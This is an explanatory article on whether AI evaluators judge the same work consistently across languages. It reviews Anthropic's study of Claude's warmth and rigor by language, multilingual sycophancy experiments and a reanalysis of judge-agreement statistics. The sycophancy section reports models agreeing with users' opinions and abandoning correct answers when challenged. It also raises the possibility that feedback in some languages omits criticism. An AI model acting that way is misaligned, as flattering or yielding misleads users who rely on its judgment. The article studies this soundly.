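# Do AI evaluators judge the same work equally in different languages?

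## What it means to judge work the same way in every language

An AI evaluator is an AI model that scores, ranks or criticises a piece of work. The work may come from a person, such as a bakery owner who asks a chatbot what is wrong with her business plan, or from another AI model, since developers routinely use AI evaluators to grade their own systems' writing. Both uses occur in many languages. Suppose the owner writes her plan in English and again in Hindi, with the same costs, sales forecast and mistake about the rent, and submits each version separately. If the English plan gets 6 out of 10 and the Hindi plan gets 7, something other than the plan has affected the grade. Feedback without a grade can also differ. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* raises this possibility for one business plan discussed in Hindi and in Russian.

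The two versions of the bakery plan are parallel texts, meaning versions of one text in different languages that their makers intend to have the same content. A language gap is a systematic difference in judgment between parallel texts, or between parallel requests. The difference must be systematic because AI evaluators can give a slightly different grade when someone runs the same request again, so one pair of unequal grades proves little.

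Much of the research examines whether gaps are wider for lower-resource languages, those with comparatively little text available for training models. Researchers draw the line in different places. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, put it at about 1% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, so Persian (0.88%) and Arabic count as lower-resource. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, sort languages into four groups and place Persian and Arabic in the second-highest, well above Yoruba or Amharic. Results for "lower-resource languages" in two papers may therefore cover quite different languages.

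### How an AI evaluator produces a judgment

A judge model is a general large language model (LLM), like those behind chatbots, given written instructions to grade or compare work. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) divides the typical instructions into a role for the model, a rubric (the written grading criteria) and a required reply format. A rubric for a business plan might award points for a sales forecast with a source and deduct them for a missing cost.

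Developers train a reward model for the narrower job of outputting a number for how good an answer is. They use that number mostly to train other models to produce high-scoring kinds of answer more often. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) examines reward models that take a question and an answer, with no rubric, and return only the number. The boundary between the two types is not sharp. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *mR3*, call their system a reward model, but it takes a rubric and writes out reasons for its score.

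Both types of evaluator can give either a single score ("pointwise"), which is a grade for one piece of work on its own, such as 1 to 5, or a paired choice ("pairwise"), which is a judgment of which of two answers is better. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) treats paired choices as central to collecting preferences for training, and single scores as the form that rubric-based grading and educational feedback need. For example, a student can't tell whether she passed from hearing that her essay was better than a classmate's.

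### Where the language can change

In a single request to an evaluator, the work, the instructions, the rubric and the feedback can each be in a different language. Anugraha and colleagues make nearly the same division. They describe the evaluator as a function that takes an instruction, an input, one or more answers and a rubric, and returns its reasoning, a short explanation and a score. The instruction and rubric can be in English or in the language of the input, and so can the reasoning and explanation.

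Only the language of the work changes when a scholarship committee keeps its instructions and rubric in English but also accepts essays in Spanish. The same is true when an applicant translates her Spanish essay and submits the English version, though translation may also change the quality of the wording. Translation leaves traces in a text, known as translationese, and an evaluator may mark those down.

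A Hindi speaker might write a report in English for her employer and ask for a grade in Hindi. If an English-speaking colleague submits the same report and asks in English, only the instructions differ. This is the cleanest comparison available, because a flawed translation of the report can't explain a different grade.

An education ministry changes the rubric when it translates its marking scheme for schools that teach in another language. If it leaves the scheme in English, the rubric and the answers are in different languages, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that scores may partly reflect this mismatch. Feedback can also be in a different language from the work, as when a teacher asks for comments in Polish on a pupil's English essay so that the parents can read them. Some set-ups give the evaluator a model answer to compare with the work, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic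 AI* (2026) calls reference-guided scoring, and the model answer's language can differ too.

In ordinary use, the language changes in several of these places at once. The bakery owner who writes her plan, asks about it and gets her answer in Hindi has changed three, so if her grade differs from the English one, nobody can tell which change is responsible. Two languages and four places make 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and comparing all-English with all-Hindi covers only two. Experimenters choose among the others. Mehrabi and colleagues, for instance, distinguish three arrangements for grading work in another language: keep the instructions in English, translate the instructions and rubric into the language of the work, or translate the work into English. A reward model without a rubric or comments has fewer places where the language can vary, so a gap between languages in a reward model doesn't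 measure quite the same thing as a gap in a judge model, even on the same texts.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

Suppose an evaluator grades three business plans out of 10, in English and in faithful Hindi translations, with three runs of each version. The scores in the table below are invented, and a single number means all three runs agreed.

| Version | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Comment on plan B's forecast |
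|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8 | 6 | 5 | "The forecast has no source" |
| Hindi, constant shift | 9 | 7 | 6 | Same as in English |
| Hindi, changed order | 6 | 8 | 5 | Same as in English |
| Hindi, noisier judgments | 6, 8, 10 | 4, 6, 8 | 3, 5, 7 | Same as in English |
| Hindi, changed criticism | 8 | 6 | 5 | "A promising forecast" |

With the constant shift, every plan scores one point higher in Hindi. The plans stay in the same order, so choices between pairs of plans come out the same in both languages and don't reveal the shift. Zhou and colleagues compare this to restaurant ratings. A rating of 3.5 stars on the Japanese site Tabelog can mean an excellent restaurant, while 4.5 on Google Maps in the United States is ordinary, yet the two sites could agree on which of two restaurants is better. The shift matters once someone accepts only work that scores above a cut-off. With a cut-off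 of 6, only plan A is accepted in English, but both A and B are accepted in Hindi.

The changed order is harder to see in an average. Plan A falls by two points and plan B rises by two, so the three plans still average 6.3 in both languages, even though a bank with money for one loan would fund a different bakery. Asking the evaluator to choose between A and B in each language would reveal a flip, which is a change in the preferred answer when only the language changes.

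In the noisier case, each plan's average over three runs matches its English score, but single runs can be off by two points. Repeat variation, the amount by which an evaluator's judgments differ when someone runs the same request again in the same language, is zero in English here and large in Hindi. With a cut-off of 6, plan A fails one Hindi run in three and plan B passes one in three. A tester who ran each Hindi request only once might get a 6 for plan A and an 8 for plan B, and wrongly conclude that the evaluator ranks the plans differently in Hindi. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) guard against this mistake in *JHealthBench-L* by measuring how often verdicts change on re-grading alone and comparing that with the changes they want to explain.

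Comparing scores across languages doesn't show whether the criticism has changed. Two owners might submit the same business plan in different languages and both get a 6, but one learns that her forecast needs a source and the other learns that it is promising. For someone about to revise a plan, the comment is more useful than the score.

These patterns may well have different causes. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) suggests that a judge model's competence, calibration and cultural assumptions can each vary by language. Poor calibration would most likely produce a shift in scores, and weak comprehension would produce noise or a wrong order, but causes and patterns may not match this neatly.

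### When a difference is legitimate

Equal treatment, as Fu and Liu put it, requires judgments to depend on the content of a response and not on its language. Most of a business plan is content in this sense. If the costs exceed the revenue, they do so in every language. The same is true of a gap in a proof or a bug in a program.

Researchers who compare questionnaire scores between groups use a more exact version of the idea, scalar invariance. As *Do Cross-Group Differences in Life Satisfaction Reflect Measurement Bias or True Differences* explains it, people with the same underlying level of satisfaction should have the same scores whichever group they belong to. Carried over to graded work, with *s* for the score, *q* for the quality of the work, *ℓ* for its language and E for the average one would expect, the requirement is

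E[*s* | *q*, *ℓ*] = E[*s* | *q*]

Work of the same quality, *q*, should get the same average score in every language. Because this condition concerns only averages, an evaluator can meet it and still be noisier in one language. When people dispute whether a score difference is legitimate, they mostly disagree about *q*, that is, whether the translated work has the same quality as the original and whether quality means the same thing in both languages.

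For grammar, an evaluator should apply each language's own rules, so capitalizing every noun is correct in German but an error in English. Style is harder, since a sentence length or a degree of repetition that reads well in one language can read badly in another. A translated essay may also be worse written than its original, in which case a lower mark for style is accurate. Even a word limit can be unequal before any AI applies it, because, as Badham, Oliveri and Sireci (2025) note in *Navigating Multi-Language Assessments*, some languages need more words than others to express the same meaning.

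Human examiners have long faced this problem and have not solved it. Badham and colleagues describe how the International Baccalaureate, which offers its school exams in up to 75 languages, adapts its science papers from one language to another but develops its literature papers separately in each. Examiners from different languages meet to align their marking standards. Separate papers reflect each literature more faithfully but are harder to compare. The International Baccalaureate's *Challenges in international assessment* leaves open when language versions are variants of one subject and when they are different subjects. In *Summative assessments in a multilingual context*, Badham and Furlong also saw risks of bias in asking judges to compare literary essays in English directly with those in Spanish.

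Other differences depend more on place than on language. A rubric for medical advice may give credit for the right emergency number, which in Japan is 119. Hisada and colleagues argue that such a rubric needs localising, meaning that experts adapt its criteria to local institutions and usage, because a literal translation would deny credit to the correct Japanese answer. One of their source criteria penalised wording that was unnatural in Portuguese, and it would have to refer to Japanese instead to be used on a Japanese text.

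However, the language someone writes in is not a reliable sign of where they are. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* that a question in Spanish may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. They also concede that people rely on language when they have no other clue. A business plan usually names a city, and that city's rents and taxes are then the ones that matter, whatever language the owner writes in. Resck and colleagues make a similar argument about users who have said who they are. If a model answers a British user's question about literature with Shakespeare in English and with Cervantes in Spanish, the language has overridden what the user told the model.

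The most substantial disagreement is about politeness. Bui and colleagues separate adapting the content of an answer from adapting its delivery, and an evaluator that softens its criticism in a language where bluntness is rude may have changed only the delivery. A sensible test is whether the reader learns the same thing in both languages. The two comments agree if the Hindi-speaking owner takes a gentle phrase as a warning that her forecast needs a source, but if she takes it as approval, she has received a different judgment, however natural the Hindi. Anthropic is unsure how much such variation is desirable.

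An evaluator can treat languages too similarly or too differently. Training a model to be consistent could suppress differences that ought to be there, a risk that *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) raises for questions rooted in a culture. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that fairness sometimes requires recognising differences between groups, but that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is discrimination. For grades, the burden seems to fall on whoever defends a difference to name the rule of grammar, local fact or convention that accounts for it, rather than just say that, for example, Hindi plans usually score higher.

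### Consistency and correctness

An evaluator can treat all languages alike and still be useless. For example, one that gives every plan a 7 in every language has no language gap. Fu and Liu warn that high consistency can come from uniformly wrong judgments, so they also measure accuracy.

Equal accuracy across languages does not guarantee consistent verdicts. Resck and colleagues imagine a model that is right 60% of the time in each of two languages but makes entirely different mistakes in each. Out of 100 yes-or-no verdicts, 40 would be wrong only in the first language, 40 wrong only in the second, and 20 right in both. The model would be equally accurate in both languages but give the same verdict on only 20 of the 100 items.

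A gap also doesn't show which language got the right score. If the bakery plan deserves a 7, the evaluator was too strict in English, and lowering the Hindi score to match would close the gap but make both scores wrong. Adding more evaluators may not help. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026) gives the example of a panel in which every evaluator scores Swahili five points too low. The paper's method compares the evaluators with one another, so it would not remove an error they all share. Finding that error requires an outside reference, such as human grades. For a business plan in Swahili, the graders need to read Swahili well and know something about business, and they will not always agree.

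## Claude's feedback in twenty languages

The business plan discussed in Hindi and in Russian comes from a study that Anthropic published on 13 July 2026. Its researchers measured how the character of replies from Claude, the company's AI model, changed with the language across 309,815 anonymised conversations. Because people had held these conversations for their own purposes, the study describes Claude in ordinary use but does not compare replies to the same piece of work.

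### From conversations to four axes

The conversations date from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. Anthropic sampled about 5,000 conversations for each of the 60 combinations of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. Sonnet 4.6 was the default free model and Opus 4.7 a paid one, according to The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (2026). Equal sampling is useful because, if speakers of one language mostly used the free model, a plain average would mix the effect of the language with the effect of the model.

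The sample includes only conversations in which the user gave Claude a subjective task, one with no single right answer. Such tasks include feedback on a business plan, but also advice about a new job or a quarrel with a friend.

Anthropic measured the "values" that Claude's replies reflect, such as encouragement or accuracy. It does not claim that Claude holds values of its own. The researchers started from 3,307 values that an earlier Anthropic study, *Values in the Wild* (2025), had found in Claude's conversations, and merged similar ones by hand into 339. A Claude model then read 309,815 conversations and marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in each one.

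To simplify the table, the researchers used dimensionality reduction, a family of statistical techniques that look for columns that tend to go together. Replies marked as warm are often marked as encouraging and positive too, and less often as rigorous or accurate, so one number can stand in for many columns. In the most common form of the technique, that number is a weighted sum:

position = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₃₃₉*x*₃₃₉

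Each *x* records whether a value is present, and each *w* is a weight calculated from the data. Weights are positive for values at one end of the axis and negative for those at the other. A fairly small group of values dominates each of Anthropic's axes, since about 250 to 280 of the 339 contribute less than average. Once every conversation has a position, the researchers can average the positions for each language.

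An invented example with four values shows how to read such a position. Encouragement and positive framing each have a weight of +1, and accuracy and transparency each have a weight of −1. A comment on the bakery plan that corrects the rent and is open about what it leaves out counts as accurate and transparent, so it sits at −2, towards rigor. Adding encouragement and positive framing to the same comment moves it to 0. The comment is now warmer but still contains every correction.

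Hindi and Russian speakers may ask Claude for different things, or ask in different ways. The researchers therefore also had Claude identify each conversation's task, its topic and the values the user expressed, and they adjusted for all three. Roughly, they compared Hindi conversations with Russian ones in which similar users wanted similar help.

### The results by language

The procedure produced four axes. The first runs from deference, which means accommodating what the user wants, to caution about risk and harm. The second runs from warmth to rigor, and the third from depth of explanation to brevity. The fourth runs from candor about uncertainty to execution, which means delivering a polished and confident answer.

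| Axis | Languages leaning most to the first | Languages leaning most to the second |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth vs. rigor | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Candor vs. execution | Dutch | Indonesian |
| Deference vs. caution | Arabic | English |
| Depth vs. brevity | English | Arabic |

Claude's responses differed most between languages in warmth and rigor. In Hindi and Arabic, Anthropic found more polite language, more humor and playfulness, and more affirmation of people's ideas and work. In English and Russian, Claude more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. The study is relevant to grading because an evaluator may also do these things or fail to do them.

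The Dutch result for candor is less relevant here than the name suggests. Candor on this axis concerns Claude's own limits, and Claude stood out in Dutch for admitting its own errors. Frank criticism of a user's work falls mostly under rigor, so a Dutch speaker may hear more about Claude's mistakes without hearing more about the problems in her plan.

Anthropic reports the language results mainly by naming the languages at the ends of each axis. For the three models, it also gives distances in standard deviations (σ), which measure how far single conversations typically lie from the average. Sonnet 4.6 sits 0.14σ towards deference and Opus 4.7 0.24σ towards caution, a gap of 0.38σ. If positions follow a bell curve, a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation would be more deferential than a random Opus 4.7 one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were identical. Anthropic calls the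 differences between models small compared with the variation between conversations.

The gaps between languages could be larger or smaller than that. With about 15,000 conversations per language, even a shift of a few hundredths of a standard deviation would be distinguishable from chance, though no user would notice it in a single reply.

### From average warmth to the same business plan

The business-plan example is an illustration, since nobody in the study submitted one plan in both Hindi and Russian. Anthropic wrote that two people who ask about the same plan in those languages "may come away with different impressions of its quality". Some retellings are firmer than this. The Week presents the difference as something Anthropic saw. In *One Model, Many Personalities*, the blogger and product manager hilaryan (2026) writes that the Hindi speaker would get warmth and affirmation while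 the Russian speaker would get pushback, which may be true but was not tested.

The statistical controls only partly correct for this, because they do not cover the quality of the work. If the Russian speakers mostly uploaded finished plans for investors and the Hindi speakers mostly described early ideas, a good human adviser would press the Russian speakers harder, even if the task and topic were the same. The choice of language may also depend on the occasion. A bilingual business owner might write to Claude in English about a loan application and in Hindi about whether to open a shop.

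Another limit is that the four axes capture 15% of the variation in Claude's expressed values that remained after the controls, according to The Decoder. That figure includes differences between conversations in the same language, so it is not the share that language explains. It is respectable for a summary of 339 columns in four numbers, since four columns picked at random would hold about 4/339, or 1.2%, of the variation if all columns varied equally and independently. Still, the four axes miss most of the variation. Even the full table would not show whether Claude had noticed that the bakery's sales forecast had no source, because a mark for "accuracy" does not record which errors a reply pointed out.

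The Decoder reports that Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, did the marking. If it mistakes a customary Arabic courtesy for personal warmth, it will mark Arabic replies as warmer than an Arabic speaker would. In *Values in the Wild*, human reviewers judged that the extracted values fitted the conversation 98.8% of the time. This supports the general approach, but an overall accuracy rate can hide errors concentrated in a few languages.

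Anthropic tested for this problem by reviewing labels by hand and translating 800 conversations into eight languages. If the advice is the same in every version, an unbiased labeller should mark the same values each time, and any difference must come from the labeller or the translation. The Decoder gives no error rates from the test and reports that Anthropic still does not rule out some bias between languages. Since the differences between models are fractions of a standard deviation, a slight tendency to over-mark warmth in one language could produce a gap of similar size. The test may also miss the Arabic courtesy, because a conversation translated from English might never have contained it.

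Anthropic has some evidence that its axes measure real differences. They place Sonnet 4.6 as warm and Opus 4.7 as cautious, which matches what users and staff had said about those models. But The Decoder points out that a match with Anthropic's own descriptions is not an independent check, and the match concerns models, not languages. The language result agrees in direction with a test of identical answers in 23 languages, in which the Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic versions got higher scores.

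### Which variation is desirable

If the differences are real, Anthropic does not yet know which of them it wants to keep. Claude may be following each language's conversational norms, in which case a Hindi speaker gets suitably courteous feedback. Alternatively, Claude may come closer to the behaviour Anthropic intends in some languages than in others, so that the Hindi speaker gets feedback from a less well-trained assistant. Anthropic suspects that training for consistent values works better in languages with abundant text. It also suspects that the kind of text matters, because Claude may pick up the values of professional writing in a language whose training text includes a lot of it.

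Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how Claude should behave, does not specify how values such as warmth and honesty should vary by language. Anthropic has not yet measured how the differences affect users, though it suggests interviewing them about their trust in Claude and the quality of their decisions. It also thinks any decision on how Claude's values should vary would have to consider the views of each language's speakers.

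hilaryan expects that both explanations are partly right, and objects to treating English as the standard. Imposing English-style rigor on every language would be a bias of its own, and arguably a worse one. On the other hand, the text that developers collect for training does not always reflect how a language's speakers behave, so some of the variation is almost certainly an accident of the data. Telling the two apart, on this view, takes people who know the language and the market.

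The axis from warmth to rigor combines how Claude delivers feedback with the content of that feedback. If Claude asks the Russian-speaking owner where her forecast comes from but doesn't ask the Hindi-speaking owner, politeness is a weak defence, because Claude could have asked politely. We can't tell from the average position for Hindi how much of the shift comes from extra courtesy and how much from missing questions.

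### Agreement with users

Affirming people's work can turn into sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Two papers from 2026 test for it by giving models the same requests in several languages, so their results aren't affected by Hindi and Russian speakers bringing Claude different plans.

Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, tested three models on 353 opinions taken from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. Each prompt attributed the opinion to a friend of the user and asked whether the model agreed, disagreed or was neutral. GPT-4o translated the English prompts into five other languages and sorted the replies into the three categories. Two people checked 50 English and 50 Arabic replies and agreed with GPT-4o's sorting every time. The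 three tested models are older and smaller than those in Anthropic's study. The table shows how often each model agreed.

| Language | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21% | 45% | 36% |
| Chinese | 8% | 18% | 43% |
| English | 3% | 18% | 11% |
| French | 12% | 18% | 43% |
| Portuguese | 6% | 10% | 2% |
| Spanish | 4% | 25% | 35% |

All three models agreed at least twice as often in Arabic as in English. Otherwise, the pattern varied by model. Gemini agreed most in French and Chinese, while GPT-4o mini agreed about equally often in French, Chinese and English. Aldahlawi and colleagues measured how strongly agreement depended on language using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). It was 0.21 for Claude, 0.27 for GPT-4o mini and 0.35 for Gemini. These associations are small to moderate, but very unlikely to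 be due to chance.

Claude agreed with more opinions in Arabic than in English (73 and 11), but this doesn't necessarily show a greater wish to please, because it also disagreed with more (96 and 14). It took sides far more often in Arabic, and when it did, it sided with the friend about as often as in English (43% and 44% of the time). GPT-4o mini better fits the idea of a model that is more agreeable in Arabic, where it agreed 160 times and never disagreed. In English it agreed 63 times and disagreed 39 times. Even this difference could reflect a different opinion about religion or abortion in Arabic rather than deference to the friend, and the translation could also have made some opinions milder.

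Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, used questions with known answers to avoid disputes over opinion. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 100 from a set covering academic and professional subjects. They asked the questions in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese, but not Hindi or Arabic. After each answer, they challenged the model in the same language in four separate ways: telling it that it was wrong, saying that most people disagreed, expressing doubt, or pleading that the answer mattered a lot to them. None of the challenges proposed a different answer.

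The paper then sorts the results by whether the first answer was correct and whether the model changed it. It reserves "true sycophancy" for cases where the model abandons a correct answer, and calls abandoning a wrong one "uninformed deference", since the model may not have known the answer. The second label is a little harsh, because there is nothing foolish about reconsidering a wrong answer when told it is wrong.

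Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, showed the largest difference between languages. When users challenged its correct answers on TruthfulQA, it abandoned 64% of them in English but only 10% in Japanese, even though it had initially answered more questions correctly in English (70 of 100, against 60 in Japanese). Llama 3.1 8B abandoned between 46% and 53% of its correct answers on the same questions, depending on the language. GPT-5.4 mini abandoned the fewest, between 16% and 26%, with the highest rate in English. On the other set of questions its highest rate was in Japanese, so no language was consistently its weakest. The type of challenge affected this model more than the language did. On TruthfulQA it abandoned 39% of its correct answers when the user flatly called them incorrect, and at most 17% under any other challenge.

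Separating lack of knowledge from lack of firmness is useful for feedback too. If an evaluator praises the bakery plan in Hindi and doesn't mention the mistake about the rent, it may have seen the mistake and kept quiet, or it may not have understood the Hindi well enough to see it. The praise looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Pokharel and Agrawal found that prompting the model to reason step by step, or to work through the question in English first, reduced sycophancy more than telling it to stand firm.

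Neither experiment, however, measures how generously a model grades. A grade is normally the model's first judgment, and a model yields to pressure only after someone objects. One evaluator might give the bakery plan a 5 and raise it to 7 when the owner protests, while another might give it a 7 at once and refuse to move, so the owner ends up with the same score. Only the first evaluator would look sycophantic in a test with pushback, but a scholarship committee that submits each essay once would get inflated scores only from the second. Pressure can also lower a grade. A student who says that 8 seems too high might talk a pliable evaluator down to 6.

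The friend's opinions are further from grading, since the prompt contains no work to judge. A model could agree with a claim about climate change and still give a low mark to the essay that makes it. Pokharel and Agrawal deliberately left out subjective tasks, because without a correct answer it is hard to say whether a changed answer is a mistake. Grading an essay or a business plan is mostly subjective. The two papers show that the language of a conversation can change how readily a model agrees or gives way, but Qwen's weakness in English suggests that models may not yield most easily in the languages with the warmest tone.

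### Advice in English and Chinese

Language can also change what a model recommends when the user expresses no opinion. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* describes an experiment in which Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang asked OpenAI's GPT and ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, the same questions in English and Chinese. The models rated statements about loyalty to a group, for example, and judged whether a person's behaviour came from personality or from the situation. Both models put more weight on the group and on context when answering in Chinese, and leaned towards individual goals and a more analytic style in English.

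In one task, the researchers asked GPT for advice on behalf of an insurance company choosing between two slogans, one about "your future" and the other about "your family's future". GPT leaned towards the family slogan in Chinese and the individual one in English. This difference is not clearly a mistake, because the family slogan may be the better choice in Chinese if the company's customers speak the language of the request. If the customers are the same in both cases, the difference would be hard to defend.

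The model's answers also moved noticeably towards the Chinese pattern when the researchers asked in English but told it to assume the role of a Chinese person. A business owner who describes her customers might similarly get advice that depends less on the language she writes in. That would need its own test, because her description gives the model facts about the business rather than a viewpoint to adopt.

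## Approving correct answers in 25 languages

Advice about a slogan has no right answer, so it is hard to call a judge mistaken when its verdict changes between languages. Fu and Liu avoided this problem by giving judge models only answers known to be correct. Later papers repeat their main result, an average agreement between languages of about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In this test, a judge can score 0.3 while giving the same verdict in two languages about 96% of the time, so a low score does not necessarily mean that its verdicts often differ.

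### The test

Fu and Liu used five datasets of parallel texts, each with reference answers, which the dataset's makers supply as correct. The datasets contain questions about a passage (XQuAD), maths problems (MGSM), translations from English (WMT23), summaries of documents (WikiLingua) and the next line of a conversation (XDailyDialog). Together they cover 25 languages, though none covers more than 18.

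For a German reading question, a judge model received the passage, the question and the correct answer in German. The instructions, always in English, named the language of the answer and told the judge to ignore the answer's length and explain its verdict in a sentence or two. Each judge gave a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" and, separately, a score from 1 to 5. Because every answer was correct, a perfect judge would have approved all of them in every language and scored each one a 5.

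The judges were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, two large open models (Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5), and Aya Expanse, a smaller open model trained specifically to work in many languages.

Fu and Liu used only correct answers because parallel sets of wrong answers are hard to obtain, and they acknowledge this limitation. One advantage is that any rejection is a mistake, as long as the reference answer is good. That assumption is safe for maths but less so for translations, because the German and Japanese translations of an English sentence are separate pieces of writing and one may actually be worse than the other.

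### How Fleiss' kappa measures agreement

Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa (κ), a statistic for agreement among several raters judging the same items. They treated each language as a rater.

Suppose a judge checks the same answer in 11 languages, approving it in ten and rejecting it in one. The 11 languages form 55 pairs, and the two verdicts match in 45 of them, or 82%. The observed agreement, *P*, is the average of this percentage over all the answers.

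Some agreement would occur even if the judge handed out its verdicts at random. If it approves a share *a* of all answers, two random verdicts are both approvals with probability *a*² and both rejections with probability (1 − *a*)². The agreement expected by chance is therefore

*P*ₑ = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

and kappa is the part of the remaining room for agreement that the judge actually achieves:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

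Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table gives averages over the five judges, calculated from the results in Fu and Liu's preprint.

| Task | Answers per language | Approved | Kappa, yes/no | Kappa, grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions (XQuAD) | 1,191 | 92% | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Maths (MGSM) | 250 | 71% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Translation (WMT23) | 196 | 84% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
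| Conversation (XDailyDialog) | 996 | 81% | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Summaries (WikiLingua) | 142 | 68% | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The average over all tasks is 0.24 for yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. The published figure of about 0.3 fits only the yes/no verdicts of the three most consistent judges, GPT-4o (average 0.34), Aya (0.27) and Qwen (0.27).

Fu and Liu suggest that grades are less consistent because the judge has more options. Kappa also exaggerates the difference because it counts a 4 and a 5 as the same amount of disagreement as a 1 and a 5. It doesn't show whether grades are systematically higher in some languages.

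Fu and Liu also compared each language with English, using a two-rater version of kappa. On the reading questions, kappa was between 0.30 and 0.61 for German and Spanish. The lowest value they mention is 0.002, for Llama's verdicts on maths in Telugu. They conclude that judge models are less reliable in lower-resource languages.

Consistency did not improve steadily with model size. On translations, the version of Qwen with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was more consistent than the one with 72 billion. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised kappa on reading questions somewhat, from 0.25 to 0.32. Replacing the general rubric with a more detailed one brought it back down to 0.22.

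### Why a good judge can have a low kappa

Kappa misleads when nearly all verdicts are the same, because chance agreement is then already close to 100%. Two results from the preprint illustrate the problem. Fu and Liu report approval rates and kappas but not the observed agreement, which can be recalculated by rearranging the formula:

*P* = *P*ₑ + κ(1 − *P*ₑ)

On the reading questions, Aya approved 96.86% of answers and had a kappa of 0.2999:

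*P*ₑ = 0.9686² + 0.0314² ≈ 0.939
*P* ≈ 0.939 + 0.2999 × 0.061 ≈ 0.957

On the summaries, GPT-4o approved 65.57% and had a kappa of 0.5424, the highest in the study:

*P*ₑ = 0.6557² + 0.3443² ≈ 0.548
*P* ≈ 0.548 + 0.5424 × 0.452 ≈ 0.793

Aya therefore gave matching verdicts in about 96% of language pairs and GPT-4o in about 79%, although GPT-4o's kappa is nearly twice as high. GPT-4o rejected a third of the reference summaries, and Fu and Liu suspect it applied stricter standards.

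The problem is worst for the best judges. A judge that wrongly rejected only one reading answer in 13,101 verdicts across all 11 languages would have a kappa of about zero. If it made no mistakes, both *P* and *P*ₑ would be 1, and kappa would be 0/0, which is undefined. Moons and Vandervieren (2025) point out in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* that Fleiss' kappa can reach 1 only if chance agreement is below 1. A judge in this test can therefore get the "ideal" kappa of 1 only by wrongly rejecting some answers, and the same ones in every language.

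Statisticians have known about this weakness for decades. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* warns of it for two raters when one outcome exceeds about 60% of cases, and recommends another statistic, Gwet's AC1. In Fu and Liu's yes/no results, the approval rate is above 60% in 21 of the 25 combinations of judge and task. For yes/no verdicts, AC1 replaces the chance agreement *P*ₑ with 2*a*(1 − *a*), which gives Aya 0.95 on the reading questions and GPT-4o 0.62 on the summaries.

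Researchers disagree about whether the formula is to blame. According to Moons and Vandervieren, Gwet objects to treating every rating as if it were random when estimating chance agreement, while Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when the cases are all alike. Both points apply to Fu and Liu's test. Every answer in it is correct, so a low kappa partly reflects the lack of variation among the answers.

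Raw agreement, by contrast, can greatly overstate consistency when one verdict dominates, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which recommends reporting both figures. In Fu and Liu's test, a judge that approved every answer without reading it would reach 100% raw agreement.

### What survives of the result

The same recalculation for all 25 combinations gives an average raw agreement of 78%. Judges therefore gave different verdicts on the same correct answer in two languages about 22% of the time, and at least one of those verdicts was wrong if the reference answer was good. Disagreement ranged from 4% for GPT-3.5 on reading questions to 42% for Llama on translations. Fu and Liu did not measure how often a judge's verdict changed when it checked the same answer again in the same language, so some of these differences might have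 occurred without a change of language.

Based on kappa, if Aya rejected a correct reading answer in one language, it had about a 32% chance of rejecting the same answer in another, compared with 3% if its rejections had been unrelated. Some answers were evidently harder for it to judge in every language, but most rejections in one language did not recur in another. When Aya rejected a correct answer, the language probably made a difference, but it rejected few correct answers.

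Comparisons between tasks are less reliable. Translation has the lowest average kappa, but its raw agreement is 81%, well above the 72% for summaries, which have the highest kappa. Maths is low on both measures, with a kappa of 0.19 and raw agreement of 68%, so the evidence of inconsistency is stronger there. Fu and Liu suggest that a judge's skill at the task matters, and that Aya did badly at maths because its developers had other priorities.

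The study's conclusion about multilingual training also depends on the measure. It found no noticeable benefit from Aya's training, but Aya's average raw agreement on yes/no verdicts is 84%, the highest of the five models and ahead of GPT-4o's 82%. The study therefore can't rule out a benefit, though the 84% doesn't prove one, because Aya differs from the other models in many ways and a lenient judge has an advantage when every answer is correct. The finding about model size has a similar weakness, because it rests on kappas for grades, and many of those grades were close to 5.

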